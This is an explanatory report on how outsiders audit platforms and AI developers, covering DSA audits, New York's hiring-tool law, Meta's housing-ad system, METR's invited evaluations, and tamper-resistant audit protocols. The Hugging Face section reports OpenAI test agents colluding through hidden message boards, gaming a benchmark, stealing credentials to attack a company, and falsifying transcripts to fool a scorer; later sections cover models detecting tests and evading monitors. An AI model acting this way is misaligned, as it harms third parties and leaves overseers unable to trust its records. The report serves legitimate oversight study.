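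The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may overstate the improvement. The three percentages for each year add up to 100%, so they leave out every obligation on which the auditor declined to conclude. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions one year, 11 of them negative. If they decline to conclude on five of those 11 the next year, the negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, without any change at the platforms.

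Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them. Some of that change may come from how KPMG counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article.

The audits were most useful for checking records that only the platform can see. In the second round, 43% of the audit reports were negative on whether the platform promptly tells people who report illegal content about its decision and how to challenge it. Auditors also found late decisions on complaints, and platforms that failed to give the required priority to reports from expert organisations known as "trusted flaggers". An outsider with a few test accounts would struggle to show any of this.

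Platforms began to publish the third round in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that the checks would push users towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

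### Testing the choice of feed

The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38). If a platform offers a choice of feeds, users must be able to find the setting easily and change it at any time (Article 27(3)). Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked this in the first round.

| Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported | What this leaves open |
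|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Recommendations changed after the auditor changed the options | How much they changed, and for how long |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | The option was available and "directly and easily accessible" | Whether choosing it changed the feed |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Not enough evidence that the options worked throughout the audit period | Whether they worked |

A stronger test would treat the choice of feed as something to measure. It could combine the simulated users that Solarova and colleagues recommend with the identical pairs that earlier TikTok audits used to measure chance differences:

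1. Open pairs of test accounts. In some pairs, one account watches football for a week and the other watches cookery. In the rest, both accounts behave identically.
2. Switch every account to the feed without profiling.
3. Move between sections of the app, close it and reopen it, and record each time whether the choice has survived.
4. Compare the feeds. If the option really ignores profiles, the football and cookery accounts should differ no more than the identical pairs do.

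The third step takes a few minutes and covers the fault that a Dutch court later found at Meta. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), Meta switched users who had chosen the feed without profiling back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam held that this breached both articles. The option was also too hard to find in several places, including the home page of Instagram's Android app.

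The ruling doesn't prove that EY's first audit was wrong, because the audit covered the year to mid-2024 and Meta may have changed the design afterwards. But the second-round reports came out within weeks of the ruling, and KPMG counted no negative conclusions on recommender systems in them for any platform, though auditors may have declined to reach a conclusion on Meta's. An appeal court upheld the ruling's main findings in March 2026, and Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In May the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its own investigations into how Facebook and Instagram present the choice (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026).

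Solarova and colleagues also noticed that a platform seemed to lose its positive result when its auditor was candid. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it couldn't test something, while EY passed YouTube on claims that EY didn't support with figures. For example, EY reported on the ban on profiled advertising to minors that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube tells minors from adults, but it gave no accuracy rate. For Meta, EY accepted the ages that users had stated, so its test could not detect a 15-year-old who had signed up as an adult.

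This comparison rests on four reports by two firms, so it may reflect a difference between EY and KPMG more than a general habit of rewarding confidence. Solarova and colleagues also read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But other reviews of the first round found similar problems. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined all 19 reports and found significant weaknesses in how auditors verified transparency practices. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at eight platforms' tools for declaring paid promotions. Every platform passed, although the auditors disagreed about what the rule meant and some tested compliance much less rigorously than others.

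### When the auditor disagrees with the client

FTI's first audit of X was the only one of the 19 to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

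For the second round, X hired BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors that they should often decline to reach a conclusion on obligations the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert thinks fear of liability is the unstated reason. BDO followed the advice. X's second audit contained no negative conclusions on any individual obligation, but its overall opinion was still negative because of the investigations.

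Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some other EU audit rules require it. X's choice is harder to defend, because X could expect BDO to stay silent on the points where FTI had found that X fell short. Pornhub rehired FTI after a negative conclusion, but that didn't make it follow FTI's advice.

The industry group's advice matters beyond X because it leaves the public without an auditor's opinion where it most needs one. In the first round, auditors declined to conclude whether Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had met their risk duties. In December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, and that the problem had stayed largely unchanged through four annual risk reports (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Meta can still contest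 these findings. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, and a clear opinion from EY that year could have given the public an earlier answer.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies a much narrower audit to many more companies. Since July 2023, an employer has needed a bias audit from the past year before using an automated tool to screen candidates. It must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

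impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. American federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) of Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this can miss bias elsewhere in the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning the two rates are equal. But if the 20 highest scores all belong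 to men and the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, no woman gets an interview.

The rules leave much of the rest to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they don't specify what access the auditor needs, or whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the tool alone would miss bias if the tool scored men and women equally but recruiters consistently picked men from its shortlist.

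*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools, and employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer could conclude that its software only assists a human recruiter and so doesn't require an audit. An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, since the ratios could help a rejected candidate sue, while fines start at $500.

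The city's enforcement has done little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department. A system that depends on complaints was always likely to struggle, because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved.

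### Meta's housing ads

The settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department set numerical targets, which went further than a duty to publish. The department had accused Meta of discrimination in housing advertising, including in how its algorithms chose who saw an ad. In 2022 Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which makes the audience that sees a housing ad more similar to the audience eligible to see it.

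Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain the metric in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ads that Meta showed to the targeted audience in the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

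If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but 62% of the ad's views go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12. About 12% of the views would have to move from men to women to close the gap. Statisticians use "variance" to mean something else.

For ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10% or less on 91.7% of ads. The target for race was 81%, with race estimated from surnames and postcodes. Meta also had targets for a stricter 5% limit and for ads with fewer views.

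VRS works by changing bids. Each time a user is about to see an ad, Meta runs an auction, and each competing ad gets a value:

value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

For example, a housing ad with a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.10 has a value of 0.30, and it loses to a rival worth 0.35. If VRS detects that the ad is reaching too few women, it can raise the bid for a woman to 15, which brings the value to 0.40 and wins the auction. It can also lower bids for groups that are seeing the ad too often. The advertiser doesn't see these adjustments.

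Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse summary figures for each housing ad with at least 300 views. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and compared the results with Meta's own and with the targets. It had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no ads of its own and received no cost data. Guidehouse could therefore confirm that Meta's figures met the targets, but not that they matched what users saw.

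Imana and colleagues ran test ads, which Guidehouse had not done. They bought two copies of each ad, at $20 a copy, and labelled only one as housing, which switches VRS on. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers used ads for things like golf and hair products. In each of 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. VRS had less variance to reduce in the tests on sex, where it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

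The experiment's weak point is its baseline. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of their own VRS ads, and ads will tend to look close to their own average. The experiment shows that VRS pulls very different ads towards a similar racial mix, but it can't establish that this mix is the one the settlement requires.

VRS made delivery fairer, but ads with it reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. With a fixed budget, these figures measure the same effect. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. The exact percentages are uncertain because the housing label may also affect delivery in other ways, and $20 campaigns may not behave like large ones. The researchers also tried dividing an ad's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than VRS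 did and cost less, so the extra cost seems to come from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

The targets have gaps too. They count views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced between the sexes. They also count every ad equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. Meta could have exempted ads like those and still met its 81% target for race. There is no evidence that it did, but Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of ads that met the limit and ads that missed it.

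Meta also said it had extended VRS to job and credit ads, where no targets apply. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its views still went to Black users, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label. The test used only one ad, repeated three times, but it suggests that the voluntary version changes who sees an ad much less than the version the settlement required.

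### Whether the access is worth the conflict of interest

Being paid by the platform doesn't stop auditors from reporting failures, but the payment probably matters most where the law leaves room for judgement. Auditors failed 43% of platforms on duties where a breach is hard to deny, such as replying promptly to users, and between 4% and 9% on the much vaguer duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Vague duties are also easier to meet, so the conflict of interest can't explain the whole difference.

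Hired auditors could make much better use of their access by also running their own tests. Imana and colleagues could buy test ads for $20, but they had to guess the baseline that Meta was already sending to Guidehouse. Guidehouse had no test ads. Nothing prevents one auditor from using both the baseline and test ads. A DSA auditor could likewise run test accounts and use the platform's logs to check that the platform had treated them like ordinary users.

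Independence is harder to fix within the current system, because the platform can replace an auditor it dislikes. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives. Rotation wouldn't have prevented X's move from FTI to BDO, since X would still have chosen the next firm. The Commission could choose the auditor instead. Peers notes that the largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervision, so they could also fund the audits without controlling who is appointed.

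## Outside evaluators invited into AI companies

The DSA's yearly audits cover platforms and search engines, but not the models that AI companies are still developing. Outsiders usually see these models only when a company invites them in and agrees terms. Much of the work published by invited evaluators in 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models.

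### What the companies claim

Leading AI developers claim that their models' dangerous abilities fall below a threshold, that safeguards stop people from misusing the models, and that monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. An invited evaluator can partly test each claim.

| Claim | How an evaluator can test it | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities fall below a threshold | Set the model tasks that need those abilities | Whether better instructions, tools or training would bring out more |
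| Safeguards hold | Try to get round them | Whether a more persistent attacker would succeed |
| Monitoring catches misbehaviour | Stage some misbehaviour and count how often the monitor notices | Whether a model might misbehave in a way that nobody staged |

The arithmetic of clean results applies here too. A monitor that catches all of 60 staged attempts could still miss 5% of similar ones.

Monitoring is the hardest of these to test without an invitation, because the monitor runs on the company's internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood through 21 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the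 ones that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this.

Claims about thresholds are getting harder to check. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much more the model can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

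The terms of access vary from one evaluation to the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. For its assessment of Anthropic that autumn, METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

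### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR reviews them using non-public evidence that Anthropic shows it. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic had, on balance, good reasons for the redactions in a report on sabotage. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

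METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could shorten the time available to test each new model. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and figures on computing power, staffing and AI use.

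METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the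 estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling of the rate, and METR's "about twice" also depends on other evidence.

Factors other than AI may also have sped up Anthropic's progress. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that other factors played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would have advanced at 1.2 times its old pace.

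Employees' impressions are a poor guide to any of this. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight, since writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it understated how close the company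 was to a factor of 2, and people who had only the public version could not have known that.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

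### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But readers can't judge that finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

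Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and added that the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also argues that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors. These reasons are plausible, but a redaction that keeps research methods from a reckless rival also protects Anthropic's lead over a careful one, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to each redaction.

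METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the report, and wants Congress to see the full version. That would let Congress check METR's reasoning without revealing the redacted material to Anthropic's competitors.

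Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the assessment can't support any claim about how much Anthropic spends on safety.

METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on invitations still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

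Anthropic loosened some limits on access while the assessment was still under way. On 15 October it announced it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Others cannot repeat METR's assessment because they don't have the data.

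### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the incident.

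The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information.

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. Their private report quoted more than a hundred passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The public report states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR was in a much better position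 here than it was at Anthropic.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through a given weakness and retrieve a "flag" that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for each other in the system they used to download software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way over five days.

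Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, though OpenAI hadn't set up that check. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some began searching for exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys, hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working credentials online. The next day the agents learned how to upload data sets that made Hugging Face's servers run their code, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

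Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so 700 is at most a few per cent of the total. But many of the others never found the message board, so this lower percentage doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had. The seven questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

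Some agents also learned to falsify their transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. These cases were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. Anyone who audits AI agents from a company's logs now has to consider that the agents may have altered the logs.

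Three people couldn't read that much material in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The classifiers that searched for falsified commands ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running on ExploitGym, and missed at least one case the investigators knew about. The team had planned only two days on site. Until the third visit, they mistook the name of a leading agent for a phase of a project.

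OpenAI released its own technical report in the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The report drew partly on the outside evaluators' work, but they didn't see it before publication, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. By OpenAI's own account, the problem started earlier and lasted longer than the period it let the evaluators examine. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, the company said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

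METR argues that a full investigation should also trace such behaviour back to the model's training and ask whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and for inviting researchers in early. It also admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from doing the same affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Some critics would prefer a body like America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes whether or not the airline invites it.

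### When a model can tell it is being tested

A model that can tell testers from real users may treat them differently, but most evaluations assume it won't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.1%, while users experience 0.9%. Running more tests would make the evaluators' estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate users experience.

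The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts from many countries, warned in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. In March, METR (2026) raised the same problem in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, where the problem could weaken the evidence that the model was well behaved.

The Hugging Face transcripts contain much reasoning about the test. At least a fifth of the agents in the data set showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases METR saw, they aimed to trick the automated scorer, not people. These agents misbehaved while recognizing that they were in a test, so test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. An agent doing ordinary work, with no score to win, might have had no reason to attack anyone.

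Evaluators can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, but they will miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. With white-box access, they can weaken the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Evaluators can also study records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. Outsiders need the company's help to weaken internal signals or study usage records, and often to read the chain of thought, because companies tend to keep the raw text private.

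### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. They also send the state regular, nonpublic summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. A company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates the law and could face a penalty. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

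Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, during an evaluation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack didn't count as a critical safety incident, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail. The companies must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require outsiders to do the testing, but a code of practice, which companies can sign as one way to show they comply, adds a commitment to use independent evaluators. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones that have already proved safe, and for companies that look for a qualified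 evaluator and can't find one. The detailed reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents that companies should report, a category that fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's definition does. It is less clear how these rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the main model in the attack.

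### Levels of assurance

Under either law, a company can describe both a brief visit and a thorough audit as independent assessment, so readers have no simple way to tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels. These range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At each higher level, the auditor needs more access and time, and takes less on trust.

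METR's investigations in 2026 would probably fall in the lower half of this scale. At Anthropic, it had eleven weeks and a lot of confidential data, but it worked from material supplied by the company, which could decline individual requests. At OpenAI, it had six days and a fixed list of questions. After its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a company that tried to game them.

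Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with less access but more independence. Their experiment on access, data and compute suggests that outside auditors could sometimes make up for limited access by sending more queries. That works for measuring something like bias between groups, but an outside auditor could have sent OpenAI's public models any number of queries without learning about a message board inside the company's test environment.

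## When the company can recognise the audit

The evaluators invited by OpenAI and Anthropic knew the companies were watching them work, but Japanese regulators who used Meta's Ad Library in 2024 may not have known that Meta was watching. They were searching the library, a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads, for scams such as fake celebrity endorsements. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had treated these searches as a test and prepared for it (reprinted in Interaksyon, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026).

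According to internal documents that Reuters saw, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users typed into the ad library to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months the searches found fewer than 100 ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent member of parliament said in an interview that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the rule. Meta then added the tactic to its global playbook, and staff built keyword lists for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for".

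Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had halved in the past year.

Stone is right that a deleted ad can't cheat anyone, but the regulators' searches represent the whole platform only if Meta treats the ads they find like all the others. If 10,000 scam ads are running and searches for the watched keywords return 500 of them, deleting those 500 clears the scams from the search results but removes only 5% of the scams on the platform. The drop in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the keywords, though people report only the scams they notice.

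The regulators could have changed their keywords often or checked a random sample of ads. Meta made changing keywords less useful by also having its systems recheck every ad that turned up in a new search. A regulator who tried an unusual keyword twice might therefore get a cleaner result the second time.

### How few answers a company has to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Japanese case and calculates how easily a company could cheat in a more formal audit. A regulator sends the company test cases, and the company returns its model's answers. Because the company can see the test cases, it can change some answers without changing the model.

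Take a lender whose model approves or rejects loans. The regulator sends 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and the lender passes if the gap between the two approval rates is within a limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, so the number of answers the lender has to change is at least

*m* = (*d* − ε) × *n*_min

rounded up, where *d* is the true gap in the test set, ε is the limit and *n*_min is the size of the smaller group. To hide an excess of 0.01, the lender has to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from women, a single changed answer could hide an excess of 0.025.

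The regulator can include check queries, for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because it has sent the same application through the public service. With *k* check queries among *n*, the chance of catching the lender is

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *q* is the chance that the lender fails to recognise a check query. With 20 check queries, two changed answers and a lender that recognises none of the checks (*q* = 1), this is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If the lender can spot one check in five, the chance falls to 7.7%.

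Adding checks is an inefficient way to improve these odds. The formula treats each check as an independent draw, which is accurate enough when there are few checks. By an exact count, a 95% chance of catching two changed answers would take about 310 check queries out of 400. A regulator who already knew the model's answers to 310 queries would have little need to ask the lender. Goyal and colleagues showed that seeing the model's hidden layers can help expose falsified answers, but regulators often receive only the answers.

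### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose to stop the company from seeing which answers the regulator will use. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The regulator and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the regulator a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it prevents the company from changing them later.
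3. The regulator picks 400 cases at random and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.

In a simplified version of the retrieval, the regulator makes a list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else, encrypts every number, and sends the list to the company. The company multiplies each number by its answer in that position and adds up the results. If the answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the regulator wants the third, the sum is 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. The encryption lets the company do this arithmetic without being able to read the list or the result, and because the company treats every position alike, it can't tell which answer the regulator received.

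This takes little computing time. After some one-off preparation, fetching one entry from a 128-kibibyte database took roughly a millisecond. A database of that size can hold about a million yes-or-no answers.

The lender now has to change enough of the 2,000 answers for a random sample of 400 to pass. The table below shows an example with a limit of 0.05, a true gap of 0.06, approval rates near 50% and 20 check queries that the lender can't recognise.

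| | Lender sees the 400 queries | Hidden queries, gap cut to the limit | Hidden queries, gap erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 2 of 400 | 10 of 2,000 | 60 of 2,000 |
| Chance of meeting the limit | 100% | About 50% | About 75% |
| Chance that the checks catch it | 9.5% | 9.5% | 46% |

Hiding the queries means the lender can no longer be certain of passing, although it doesn't make a changed answer any easier to catch. The lender can accept a high risk of failure, or it can change many more answers and run a higher risk of detection. Honest companies can fail too. As the last column shows, a lender with no gap at all among the 2,000 applications would fail a quarter of the time, because chance can easily move the gap by 0.05 in a sample of 400, so a real audit would need more queries.

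Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on credit-card defaults, predictions of reoffending and hate speech on Twitter. They simulated a company that wanted to hide half of its gap, and the chance of catching it roughly doubled in most tests. For race in the reoffending data, 50 check queries caught the company 90% of the time, up from 68%. For the hate-speech data, where the smaller language group made up only 8% of the posts, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

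The doubling is less impressive than it looks. The simulated company hides half of its gap in the ordinary audit, but in all seven hidden-query tests the reported number of changed answers is about enough to erase the whole gap, which takes twice as many changes. Godinot and colleagues assume that the company wants an 80% chance of passing, and they calculate its safety margin from a cautious inequality. A company willing to take more risk would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

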